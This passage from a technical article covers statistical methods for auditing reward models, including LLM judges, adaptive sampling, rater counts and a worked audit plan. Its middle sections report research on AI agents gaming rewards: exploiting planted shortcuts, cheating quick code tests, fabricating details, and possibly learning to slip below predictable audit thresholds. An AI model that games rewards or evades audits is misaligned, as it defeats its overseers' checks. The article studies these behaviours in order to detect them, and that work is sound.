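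A better judge might catch 80% of the reward model's errors and wrongly object to 5% of its correct choices. When e is 10%, this judge is right on 93.5% of pairs and R² is 0.46, so it could save up to 46% of the human labels. With the simple version, it would save only 28%.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this into a plan with two stages. A judge first rates all N items, and people then rate a random sample of n of them. Let n* be the number of human ratings the study would need without a judge. Solving Kim's variance equation for n gives

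n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

In Kim's example, an audit without a judge needs 200 human ratings (n*), and R² is 0.7. Adding 2,000 judge ratings gives the same precision with 65 human ratings. However many items the judge rates, the number of human ratings can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. A weak judge reduces the number only slightly. When n* is 100 and R² is 0.1, increasing the judge ratings from 200 to 400 only reduces the human ratings needed from 95 to 92.

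Kim's design can also send more items to people where the judge is less reliable. With 500 items in each of two groups, an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and the same n* of 200, the plan with the fewest human ratings takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. This kind of plan needs up to 12.9% fewer human ratings than sampling both groups at the same rate if the judge is very good on one group and poor on the other, but barely 2% fewer if the difference is moderate.

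The main risk is a pilot that overstates R². If the auditor in Kim's example plans for an R² of 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, the 65 human ratings are equivalent to about 126 ratings without a judge, not 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

Kim also assumes that the human ratings are the gold standard, and for audits with ordinary raters this assumption matters more than the pilot. When q is 75%, the R² of the better judge above drops from 0.46 to 0.05, because most of the variation in the human labels comes from mistakes that no judge can predict. If that judge rates 5,000 pairs, it reduces the number of human labels needed to estimate a 10% error rate to within 5 points from 139 to 76 when the labels are perfect, but only from 1,291 to 1,243 when they come from ordinary raters. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using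 a judge whose squared correlation with human raters is below 0.2. By that rule, this judge isn't worth using with raters who are right on 75% of pairs, even though it is right on 93.5%. The same guide recommends tuning the judge on separate data, since a judge tuned on the labelled sample would look more reliable there than on the remaining pairs.

### Limits on what a judge can save

Zhou and colleagues report that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) showed that when a judge is no better than the system under test, correcting it with human labels reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half, even if those labels are perfect.

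The arithmetic for an audit shows where the half comes from. Suppose the judge picks the wrong response exactly as often as the reward model does. The auditor gains most if the judge catches every one of the reward model's errors and makes all its own mistakes on other pairs. R² is then

(1 − 2e) / (2(1 − e))

which approaches one half as e approaches zero and is 44% when e is 10%. In practice, a judge is likely to share some of the reward model's mistakes. If it misses half of them, the saving falls to about 20%.

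Only a judge more accurate than the reward model can pass this limit. A developer with such a judge might do better to train on its verdicts, unless the judge is too slow or expensive to run during training.

Choi and colleagues tested how often a judge reduces the number of human labels needed in practice. Eight language models checked one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, which gave 56 pairings of a judge with a model. The judge saved human labels compared with a plain random audit in only 6 of those pairings, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images.

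High accuracy was a poor guide to which judges would help. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers were 84% accurate, but using them would have taken four times as many human labels as auditing directly. A judge that accepted every answer would have been about 81% accurate, because GPT-5.5 was right that often. A judge's usefulness depends on how much more often it accepts correct answers than incorrect ones. The best pairing was GPT-5.5 checking the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Even among the six successful pairings, the price of a human label at which the judge began to save money ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55.

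The count of 6 judges in 56 that saved labels depends partly on the formula. Choi and colleagues used human labels to measure how often each judge accepts correct and incorrect answers, then corrected its overall acceptance rate, as in the Rogan–Gladen method. For the 93.5% accurate judge in the earlier example, that method needs about 10% more human labels than using human labels alone, while the weighted prediction-powered estimate needs up to 46% fewer. Some of the other 50 judges might have saved labels with the weighted estimate. An auditor who already has human labels on a random sample of pairs should use the weighted estimate.

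### Choosing pairs while the audit is running

The auditor can also update both the estimate and the choice of pairs after each label. Gao and colleagues' method, AAELI (Adaptive Human Auditing and Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference), does this. It chooses items uniformly at random until it has at least 30 human labels. It then uses the labels so far to predict the human verdict on each new item from the outputs of several AI judges. Items whose verdicts are harder to predict are more likely to go to a human, and inverse-probability weights correct for the uneven selection. Betting tests turn the results into a confidence sequence.

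The test of AAELI on Chatbot Arena resembles an audit of a reward model. It estimated how often one language model's choice matched the human vote in 10,000 comparisons, where the true figure was about 62%. For an interval 10 percentage points wide, AAELI needed about 870 human labels on average, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 the best competing method needed.

Both methods need many more labels because they let the auditor stop at any time. An auditor who decided on the same precision in advance could reach it with about 363 randomly chosen labels and no AI judge. The large-sample confidence sequence described earlier, if tuned for that sample size, would need about 870 random labels, the same number as AAELI, although its guarantee is only approximate. AAELI's 21% saving is relative to other adaptive methods, not to a fixed plan.

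In Gao and colleagues' simulations with invented data, most of AAELI's saving in labels came from how it combines judges and labels, rather than from how it chooses items. With the same formulas, its learned choice of items needed 10.4% fewer labels than choosing items with equal chances to reach a width of 6 points. When every method chose items with equal chances, AAELI needed 36.4% fewer labels than a standard prediction-powered sequence to reach a width of 7 points.

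Simpler rules for choosing items gave no gain over checking at random. Checking the items on which the judges were unsure worked about as well, and checking those on which the judges disagreed with one another was markedly worse. The pairs worth checking are those whose human label is hard to predict, and disagreement among AI judges can be a bad guide to that. AAELI's intervals stayed valid when Gao and colleagues made the judges biased or gave them shared errors, because bad judges only make the intervals wider. The method assumes that the human labels are free of mistakes.

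### Why rarely checking confident cases can slow a test

Zhou and colleagues studied a pass-or-fail version of the problem. Their method, Sequential Decisions with Optimal Labelling Designs (SOLD), tests whether an update has made a language model more accurate, less accurate or neither, within a set tolerance. An AI judge estimates the result for every question, and SOLD uses these estimates to choose which questions humans label and to correct the running total. It then bets on the result after each label.

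Neyman allocation is efficient for estimation but can be very slow in such a betting test. It rarely checks questions on which the judge is confident, so a surprising result on one of them would get a very large weight. Bets must be small enough that no result can push wealth below zero, so the possibility of such a surprise keeps every bet small, even if it never happens.

The earlier sample of 5% of wide-gap pairs and 20% of narrow-gap pairs shows the effect even without a judge. Suppose an auditor wants to show that e is below 15%, with a beta of 5%, and finds no errors. If every pair is equally likely to be selected, the largest safe bet multiplies wealth by 1.176 with each correct choice, and wealth reaches 20 after 19 labels. Under the uneven plan, one wide-gap error would count as 1.9 ordinary errors, so the largest safe bet multiplies wealth by only 1.086 and the audit needs 37 labels.

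Judges that are almost certain make the problem worse. Zhou and colleagues compare two questions. On the first, the judge gives a 99% probability that only the new version is right, and on the second, it can't tell which version is better. Neyman allocation checks the first question about a sixth as often as the second, so the first limits the size of the bets about eleven times as much. SOLD avoids this by giving each question a minimum chance of selection proportional to how far its true result could fall below the judge's prediction.

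The next table compares the average number of labels with SOLD's. The simulated pools had 3,000 questions each, and the MMLU-Pro tests replayed four real model updates with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge.

| How questions are chosen | Simulated pools | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal chances, with the judge's correction | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman, half equal chances | 1.64 | 1.82 |
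| Equal chances, without a judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman, with the judge's correction | 6.49 | 9.47 |

In the hardest simulated case, Neyman allocation needed 2,743 labels when the judge was 99.9% accurate but only 1,426 when it was 93.3% accurate. SOLD needed fewer labels as the judge improved, but it was less efficient when the judge was overconfident. In the most extreme simulations of overconfidence, SOLD used almost twice as many labels as a version that adjusts the judge's probabilities to the labels collected so far.

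The second row is the most useful for an auditor because its method came fairly close to SOLD without the complicated selection rule. It gives every question an equal chance of being selected and uses the judge only to correct the estimate. All these figures assume correct labels, and a judge would help far less with raters who are right 75% of the time.

### More pairs or more raters per pair

An auditor with a budget of 1,000 labels could collect one label on each of 1,000 pairs or ten on each of 100. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted probability distributions to labels from five tasks, such as rating comments for toxicity, and generated new ratings from those distributions rather than hiding and revealing stored labels. They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500.

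Each simulation compared model A, which answered like the human raters, with model B, which did the same but with some noise added. The researchers looked for the smallest total number of ratings that reliably showed A to be better, and for the number of raters per item that worked best with that total. The next table gives the results with 30% noise for two ways of scoring the models. The first checks whether a model's most common answer matches the raters'. The second, called total variation, compares the whole spread of answers, so a 55–45 split counts differently from a 95–5 split.

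| Task (number of possible answers) | Most common answer: total ratings | Raters per item | Whole spread: total ratings | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (2) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (3) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language (2) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, first question (5) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, third question (12) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

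Comparing only the most common answer worked best with one or two raters per item in four of the five tasks. The fifth task had twelve possible answers, so a few raters often weren't enough to identify the most common one. Comparing the full distribution of answers always worked best with far more than ten raters per item.

When the target is the majority vote, it is better to spread a fixed number of ratings over more items than to use more raters per item, for two reasons. First, a small set of items may happen to suit the worse model. Second, each model in these simulations gave as many answers per item as there were raters, and its most common answer was used, so a larger panel hid more of the noisy model's errors and made it look better. In a simulation of the toxicity task with 2,500 ratings and 20% noise, the better model scored higher 86% of the time with one rater per item, but only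 56% with 25.

Only the first reason applies to an audit, because a reward model gives the same verdict on a pair however many people label it. The first reason is enough to matter. Suppose e is 10%, q is 75%, raters make mistakes independently, and the auditor uses the average of all the labels. The variance of the disagreement rate, for a fixed total of B labels with K raters per pair, is

(0.0225 × K + 0.1875) / B

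The first term comes from differences between pairs and the second from rater mistakes. For a fixed number of labels, using more raters per pair increases the first term because fewer pairs are checked. It doesn't reduce the second, because labels spread over more pairs average out mistakes just as well. Estimating e to within 5 points takes 1,291 labels with one rater per pair, 1,568 with three and about 2,540 with ten.

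More than ten raters per pair make sense when the auditor wants to know how divided people are. A reward lead of one point implies that 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring response. Checking that share on a single pair has a standard error of 14 percentage points with ten raters and 4.4 with 100. Ordinary pass-or-fail audits don't need this information, because they only check which response is better.

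Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise the research as showing that three to five raters per item are often too few and that around 1,000 ratings can be enough. Auditors should treat both numbers with care. Two of the five tasks needed 2,500 ratings when the models were scored on the most common answer, and the models in the table differed a lot. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings also cover only eight items. That worked in a simulation that drew every item from one simple distribution, but eight pairs can't represent the range of prompts a reward model has to score. Pandita and colleagues hadn't tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings because they couldn't afford enough labels.

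## What published checks of reward models have done

Outside simulations, researchers who check a reward model or automated judge usually collect few human labels. They often want to clean a dataset or support another result rather than estimate an error rate, and this affects which items they choose and what they report.

### Four human checks

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in small data-analysis tasks and measured how often AI agents exploited them to raise their scores, which is called reward hacking. Two language models judged every run, and people labelled 31 runs to check the judges. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on long research reports. Language models scored the reports against lists of criteria, and PhD-level annotators then ranked them. For *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues,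 2026), people scored responses written to satisfy or ignore a particular user's wishes. Zhu and colleagues had professional designers compare images from four AI systems.

| Check | Items and how the researchers chose them | Raters per item | Blinding and order | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 31 single runs, mostly difficult; 25 with clear verdicts | Not stated | Blind; no pairs to order | Each judge matched people on 76% | 55–91% |
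| Liu and colleagues | 331 sets of two to four reports (160 pairs), close in length and score | 3 | Not stated | 63% agreement before discussion, about 85% after | 58–68%, then 81–89% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4,320 pairs, every pairing of four designs per prompt | 5 | Sources hidden; order not stated | One rater matched the panel on 74.1% | 73–75% |
| Ma and colleagues | 2,830 pairs, written to satisfy or violate a user's wishes | 1, plus a final checker | Not stated; raters scored each response | 94.5% of pairs passed the first review | 93.6–95.3% |

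The intervals are calculated from the reported counts. Those for the research reports are based on the assumption that the agreement rates cover the 331 sets left in the benchmark. For the designs, each of the 720 prompts counts as one observation because its six pairs share the same images. The interval for the designs doesn't account for the choice of designers, and five others might have agreed at a different rate.

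The design study comes closest to an audit. It used a defined set of pairs, hid the source of each image and compared existing scorers with the majority human choice. The best scorer, HPSv2.1, was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, but it matched the designers on only 54.3% of pairs.

Only one annotator scored each pair in the check by Ma and colleagues, so it can't be used to estimate how often two people would agree. The team rewrote and rechecked any response that failed, so it is unsurprising that the final checker passed every response after two rounds. The raters also gave the rejected responses lower marks for general quality, with average helpfulness of 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the chosen ones. A reward model can therefore get some of these pairs right without any information about the user.

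### An interval for 19 matches in 25

Each of the two judges in *BAITBENCH* matched the human label on 19 of 25 decided runs, or 76%. The exact 95% binomial interval is 54.9% to 90.6%. A judge with a true accuracy of 54.9% would match people on 19 or more runs only 2.5% of the time, and a judge with a true accuracy of 90.6% would match them on 19 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

This range accounts only for chance. Prasad and colleagues say they focused on difficult runs, especially those where the judges disagreed with each other, and they don't present the result as an unbiased estimate of accuracy. The judges may well do better on ordinary runs.

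The check is still informative about mistakes the judges share. People checked 23 runs on which the judges gave the same verdict, and disagreed with that verdict on 5 of them. Across all 1,258 runs, the judges agreed with each other 93.6% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy if they tend to make the same mistakes.

The paper's main result, that 57.1% of judgements found reward hacking, depends on the judges' accuracy. If a judge is equally accurate on honest and dishonest runs, the Rogan–Gladen correction changes 57.1% to about 59% at an accuracy of 91% and about 64% at 76%. At 55%, it gives an impossible rate of more than 100%. Checking a random sample of about 139 runs would measure an accuracy near 90% to within 5 percentage points, and would cost little compared with running the agents.

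Finding few errors in a small check doesn't rule out a much higher error rate. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) checked 50 of an AI judge's labels by hand and found one borderline error. Even if those 50 labels were a random sample, the 95% interval for the judge's error rate would extend up to 10.6%.

### Human agreement as a limit on measured accuracy

Even a perfect reward model disagrees with raters whenever they are wrong, so low agreement between raters suggests that a benchmark can't distinguish a good reward model from a perfect one.

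The annotators in *DeepResearch RewardBench* agreed 63% of the time before discussion. If this is the average agreement between two annotators, and every set is treated as a pair of reports, each annotator's accuracy is about 75% by the formula linking agreement to accuracy. If it is instead the share of pairs on which all three picked the same winner, their accuracy is about 86%. Just over half of the sets contained three or four reports, which are harder to rank identically, so accuracy on pairs may be higher than either estimate.

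Agreement rose to about 85% after the annotators discussed the cases they had ranked differently. The same formula would give an accuracy of 92% for that figure, but it assumes independent mistakes, and discussion removes that independence. Suppose three annotators are each right on 75% of pairs. If they always adopt the majority view, their agreement rises to 100% and their accuracy to 84.4%. If they always adopt the view of the most confident annotator, who is no more accurate than the others, agreement still rises to 100% but accuracy stays at 75%. The formula would give an accuracy of 100% in both cases.

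Discussion can still improve the reference judgement, for example when one annotator points out a factual error the others missed. An auditor should record each annotator's independent label before the discussion, use those labels to estimate rater accuracy, and count the agreed verdict as one judgement instead of three.

Liu and colleagues discarded the sets on which the annotators couldn't agree. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes some of the hardest cases, so the benchmark's error rate doesn't apply to all research reports.

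The two highest-scoring models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2, matched the benchmark on 91.9% and 87.5% of pairs, above the agreement rate that the annotators reached after discussion. Models can score above human agreement here because the preferences originally came from language models. GPT-4.1 had helped to score some of the reports at an early stage, and another model from the Kimi family had helped to filter them. People checked the labels, which reduces this problem, but they saw only sets that had already passed the automated filters.

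The 74.1% that Zhu and colleagues report for designers counts each rater's own vote towards the majority, because their formula divides the larger number of votes by five. They describe it as one rater's accuracy against the other four. Under this formula, five people choosing by coin toss would score 68.75% on average, not the 62.5% that the paper gives.

The paper's vote counts make it possible to remove the rater's own vote. The designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. In a 4–1 split, the four designers on the winning side each match the majority of the others. In a 3–2 split, the two on the losing side don't, while the other three face a tie, which counts as half a match. The average is

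0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 60%

A small model that the researchers trained on these designs reached 61.1%. It predicts the panel about as well as another designer would, though its score is well below the 74.1% ceiling.

### Reward Auditor: a test of confidence

*Reward Auditor*, which first appeared in December 2025, needs no new human labels. Zang and colleagues use it to test whether a reward model becomes less confident in the right answer when the text changes in ways that shouldn't matter. For each pair of responses in an existing benchmark, they use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the model's two scores into a confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the preferred response. They then alter the text and calculate the confidence again.

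They test ten kinds of alteration. Five change the prompt: emphasis marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a meaningless username, a meaningless web link and typing errors. The other five change the responses: synonyms, added length, a structured layout, translation, and translation with a structured layout.

The test is paired, because it compares each confidence with the one for the same pair before the change. Differences in difficulty between pairs then cancel out. To find out whether the average drop could be chance, the researchers flip the sign of each pair's drop at random and recalculate the test statistic, and they repeat this many times. If c of B random versions give a result at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

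(c + 1) / (B + 1)

They also divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to measure the effect size. A reward model fails only if the p-value is below alpha and the effect size exceeds a margin that the user sets.

*Reward Auditor* adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false alarms across the ten tests. The ordinary version sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5%. It finds the largest p-value that meets its limit and flags that test and every test with a smaller p-value. If five p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.9%, 1.8% and 2.4%, and the rest are above 20%, the procedure flags all five, while the Bonferroni correction, which uses a limit of 0.5% for every test, flags two. The adapted version also relaxes the limits for groups of alterations in which real effects seem common.

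The researchers applied the framework to 26 reward models. On ordinary chat, translation significantly lowered confidence in 22 of them, synonyms in 20, and extra spaces around punctuation in only 3.

These results don't give an error rate. If an alteration lowered a model's confidence from about 90% to about 70% on every pair, the model would fail even though it still ranked every pair correctly. A model that was wrong on 30% of pairs both before and after the alteration could pass. *Reward Auditor* can find weaknesses that a human audit of ordinary text would miss, but it can't replace that audit.

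### Whether the error rate predicts harm in training

An auditor usually wants a low error rate because a policy will train on the reward model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of that training. They trained ten reward models, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the true standard and treated the other nine as imperfect copies of it. They then compared each copy's accuracy with how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved by optimising against that copy.

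The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but models with similar accuracy could produce quite different ones. On mathematics prompts alone, the correlation under PPO fell to 0.15.

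Drawing the test responses from the policy itself didn't consistently raise the correlation, which fell to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose to 0.65 for PPO. There is still reason to audit a policy's own responses, because a test can rank several reward models correctly while getting each one's error rate wrong.

Real reward models learn consistent tendencies, which random label flips don't reproduce. In newer experiments by Wang and colleagues, two reward models from different model families had the same accuracy on held-out pairs, 79.8%, measured against two stronger reward models. Policies trained on the first reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97–100% of tests. Policies trained on the second did so in 17–30%, but they left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy.

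The amount of wasted optimisation differed much less between the two reward models. The researchers measured this as the share of a policy's reward gain that had no matching gain under the standard. For policies from one model family, this share was 41% with the first reward model and 43% with the second. For a weaker family, the shares were 61% and 66%. In a best-of-64 test, the average share fell from 42% to 17% as the reward models' training data grew from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. Better reward models therefore reduced the problem overall, but their accuracy alone wasn't enough to predict which bad habit a policy would learn.

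An ordinary random audit could have missed both habits, since few prompts in this dataset were about things that don't exist. The auditor should add such prompts as a separate category, and read the reward model's mistakes as well as count them.

Zang and colleagues report a stronger link with their own measure. For each of ten reward models, they trained one policy with ordinary text and one with altered text, then had GPT-5 compare the two. The rank correlation between a reward model's measured weakness and the win rate of the policy trained with altered text was −0.88. With ten models, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.55 to −0.97, and choosing five strong and five weak models probably exaggerated the correlation. The comparison also measures only how well training withstands altered text, so a reward model that produced the same bad habit in both policies would do well.

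Ma and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on their benchmark predicted the results of best-of-N and PPO better than earlier personalised benchmarks did. A benchmark that resembles the intended use seems a better guide than general accuracy. But the experiments by Wen, Wang and Zang all used other models to judge the trained policies, so they don't show how closely a human-measured error rate would predict harm to users.

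### Audits that correct rewards during training

Two papers from October 2026 use audits to change what a policy learns. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on programming problems with a quick test that the models could pass by cheating. A full test suite rechecked about a third of the answers that passed. An undetected cheat earned a reward of 3.5, an honest failure earned 0.5, and a detected cheat earned −2.5.

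The policy wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training reinforced the answers that received above-average rewards. At the start, about a quarter of all answers were cheats. The next table shows the share of cheats in the last ten of 40 training steps.

| Which passing answers the audit checked | Share of cheats at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Single answers at random | 45.6–55.8% |
| Whole groups at random | 36.3–51.7% |
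| Groups with the fewest passing answers first | Near zero |

Targeted audits worked in all three repetitions and used about half as many checks as random ones, because the audit budget shrank as cheating declined. A cheat gains most when few other answers in its group pass. In a group of 16 with no malformed answers, a lone passing answer is 3.75 standard deviations above the average, while each of 12 passing answers is 0.56 above it. When detected cheats carried no extra penalty and earned the same 0.5 as honest failures, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left cheating at 46%, no better than checking eight random groups.

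Wang and colleagues found less difference between random and targeted audits. Their targeted audits checked responses on which two ordinary reward models disagreed. They replaced the reward on each audited response with the score from their stronger reward models, minus a penalty if that score was far from the original reward. Random audits raised the final policy's win rate over the starting model by 0.28 percentage points per thousand checks, and targeted audits raised it by 0.26. Targeted audits produced the highest win rate, 73.1%, about 2.3 points above random audits at the same planned rate, but the 95% interval for that difference included zero. The targeted audits also checked 8.2% of responses instead of the planned 5%.

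The size of the penalties probably explains part of the disagreement. With a third of passing answers audited at random, a cheat in the programming experiment still earned an average of

0.33 × (−2.5) + 0.67 × 3.5 = 1.52

which is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. The random audits of Wang and colleagues used fines large enough to cancel the average benefit of further exaggeration.

Larger penalties can also make random audits effective against cheating, but they add noise. On a set of arithmetic puzzles, Li and colleagues increased the correction for each detected cheat to account for unchecked answers, as in inverse-probability weighting. Cheating fell below 1%, but the policies' solve rate on new puzzles was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than with targeted audits. Wang and colleagues found that frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones.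 With the same expected fine, auditing 20% of responses gave a win rate of 71.4%, while auditing 2% gave 67.2%, barely above the 66.6% without audits.

A policy may also learn to avoid a predictable audit. Under the targeted rule, 3.7% more responses than expected fell just below the threshold for a check, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The interval for the difference narrowly included zero, so the evidence is preliminary.

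An audit has to represent the whole population if it is used for measurement, but not if it is only used to improve the policy. In the first five steps of the programming experiment, targeted checks found cheating in 55–63% of the answers they examined, compared with 44–46% for checks of random groups. The targeted figure would overstate how common cheating was among passing answers, and weighting couldn't fix this because the groups with the most passing answers had no chance of being checked.

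Both papers used automated auditors, and replacing them with people would be impractical. Auditing 5% of the responses in one of the longer training runs requires about 15,400 checks, which would take people more than 500 hours at two minutes each. Human raters would also make mistakes. If 45% of the audited answers were cheats and raters were right 75% of the time, about 29% of the penalties would fall on correct answers.

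A developer who uses audits to correct training still needs a separate random sample to measure the reward model. The labels on that sample must stay out of training, because a policy trained on the auditor's judgments may also learn what the auditor overlooks.

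## One audit worked through from plan to verdict

The audit in this section is a made-up example. A developer plans to use a reward model to train an assistant that answers tenants' questions about renting. The reference judgement is an experienced housing lawyer's verdict on which of two answers gives better advice. The reward model should pass if its error rate e is 10% and fail if it is 20%, with an alpha of 5% and a beta of 10%. The raters are members of the public, and the auditor expects them to match the lawyer on 80% of pairs.

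That value of q is a guess, but a reasonable one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. If their mistakes on the two occasions were independent, q would be 80%. Their accuracy could be lower, because people often repeat their own mistakes, or higher, because the option of calling two responses "about the same" may have reduced the agreement. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.47 among four annotators who compared long answers. On similar assumptions, that implies a q of about 84%.

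### The plan if q were certain

With a q of 80%, error rates of 10% and 20% become disagreement rates of 26% and 32%, by the conversion in the section on rater mistakes. The two-risk formula then gives

n = [(1.645 √(0.26 × 0.74) + 1.282 √(0.32 × 0.68)) / 0.06]² ≈ 484 pairs

The sensR help page *Sensory discrimination power analysis* describes a function that can check this exactly. The function takes pd, the chance of noticing a difference, so the auditor enters the agreement rates of 74% and 68% as 48% and 36%, with a guessing rate of one half. The auditor selects the "similarity" option because a bad reward model agrees with raters less often. The exact power is about 89%, slightly below the target.

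Wald's test, from the section on stopping early, would need fewer labels. If k of the first n labels disagree with the reward model, the boundary lines in ISO's standard for taste panels become

fail if k ≥ 0.289n + 9.89, and pass if k ≤ 0.289n − 7.70

The test would take about 232 labels on average for a reward model with a 10% error rate and 266 for one with a 20% error rate.

### Why 484 pairs are too few

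All these numbers assume that q is exactly 80%. Suppose the auditor measures it with 200 control pairs. The standard error of q is then 2.8 points, and by the formula in the section on rater mistakes, this alone adds

(0.8 / 0.6) × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 3.8 points

of standard error to an estimated error rate of 10%. With 484 audit pairs and 200 controls, the real alpha would be about 12% and the real beta about 17%. Wald's test would be no safer, because it is just as vulnerable to a wrong value of q.

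To meet both risks, 1.645 standard errors at an e of 10% and 1.282 standard errors at an e of 20% must together fit into the 10-point gap. With 800 audit pairs and 570 control pairs, the two standard errors are

√(0.26 × 0.74/800 + 0.8² × 0.16/570) / 0.6 = 3.42 points

√(0.32 × 0.68/800 + 0.6² × 0.16/570) / 0.6 = 3.22 points

and 1.645 × 3.42 + 1.282 × 3.22 = 9.75 points, which just fits. With 484 and 200, the total is 14.1 points. By the same formula, fewer than about 190 controls could never be enough, however many audit pairs the auditor added.

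In *Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys*, Liu (2026) found the same kind of floor in plans for a survey that uses an imperfect questionnaire. The existing data on the questionnaire's accuracy kept the survey's margin of error from falling below 2.9 points, and the target was 2. Splitting the budget between survey participants and new accuracy checks met the target in 53.15% of simulations, compared with 0.03% when almost the same amount was spent on participants alone. Liu's rule sets each sample size in proportion to the square root of the sample's contribution to the variance divided by its unit cost. If e is 10% and audit and control labels cost the same, that gives about 580 controls for 800 audit pairs.

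So 42% of the labels go to controls, far more than usual. In the training phase of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a project to collect preferences, attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks. That share may be enough to catch careless annotators, but in this audit it would give only 129 controls out of 1,370 labels, too few to measure q.

### The draw and the schedule

The population is every pair of answers the current policy could write to tenants' questions. The auditor draws 1,000 questions at random from recent logs, has the policy write two answers to each, and uses the first 800 pairs, keeping the other 200 as replacements.

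The controls come from an archive of 700 pairs that the lawyer judged for an earlier project. The developer has since trained the reward model on this archive, so the model would look too accurate if the auditor tested it on these pairs. The raters have never seen them, so the auditor can still use them to measure the raters' accuracy.

Raters answer one question, "Which answer gives this tenant more accurate and useful advice?", and then say how sure they are. They don't see the reward model's choice or scores. They have to choose even when they are unsure, whereas the annotators of the training data for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) discarded pairs they couldn't decide between.

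The reward model's choice comes first in half of each rater's audit pairs, and the lawyer's choice comes first in half of the controls, for the reasons given in the section on position bias. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of long videos, uses a shared random seed to decide which side the preferred answer appears on. If the auditor also uses a seed and saves it, anyone can reconstruct the order later.

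| Part of the plan | Amount |
|---|---|
| Labels | 800 audit pairs and 570 controls, one rater each |
| Reading time | 4 minutes per pair |
| Total time | 91 rater-hours |
| Each rater's day | 27 or 28 pairs in two sessions of about 55 minutes |
| Labelling dates | February 1–12, 2027, with five raters |
| First look | February 5, after 400 audit pairs and 285 controls |
| Final look | February 12, or February 16 if replacements are needed |
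| Cap | 1,630 labels, including discarded ones |

The daily workload is close to that of *MRMR* (2025), a search benchmark whose annotators took about 10 minutes per question and had a recommended limit of 10 questions a day. Reading time is the least certain part of the budget. CH-Wang's annotators, who also had a source document to read, took 419 seconds per comparison. At that speed, this audit would take about 160 rater-hours and three and a half weeks.

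The cap allows for discarded labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 main judgements, or 15.5%. At that rate, 1,630 labels would leave about 1,377 usable ones.

At the first look, the reward model fails if its corrected error rate is above 21% and passes if it is below 7%. Otherwise, labelling continues, and at the final look the model fails if the rate is above 15.5%. A direct calculation, without the approximate standard errors above, gives an alpha of 4.4% and a beta of 9.0% for the final look alone. The early look raises them to at most 4.9% and 9.6%. It also reduces the average number of labels to about 1,180 for a good reward model and 1,080 for a bad one.

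### What to write down before the first label

The auditor dates the plan and gives a copy to someone outside the team. It contains

- the population, the random draw, the seed and the wording of the question;
- the lawyer's verdict as the reference, with any ties that the lawyer finds reported separately;
- both error rates, both risks and the assumed q;
- the number of labels at each look, the limits and the cap;
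- the rule for discarding a session, which is that the rater failed two obvious attention checks;
- no verdict if measured accuracy is below 78%, because alpha would reach about 6% and beta about 11%, or if the cap leaves too few usable labels;
- no pass if the lawyer, rechecking 60 random pairs on which the rater and the reward model agreed, finds six or more joint mistakes.

The attention checks are separate from the 570 controls. A session contains only about six controls, so a careful rater can do badly on them by chance. Discarding sessions with poor control results would make the remaining raters look more accurate than they are.

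A written rule matters most when the result is disappointing. The plan for *Whose Gold?* required the researcher to report a null result and stop, rather than add more models in search of a different result. Drug regulators follow the same principle. EMA's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* covers trials that change course after an interim analysis, provided the changes are specified in advance.

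### The verdict

On February 5, raters disagree with the reward model on 112 of 400 audit pairs (28%) and get 228 of 285 controls right (80%). The reward model's estimated error rate is (0.28 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60 = 13.3%, which is between the two limits, so labelling continues.

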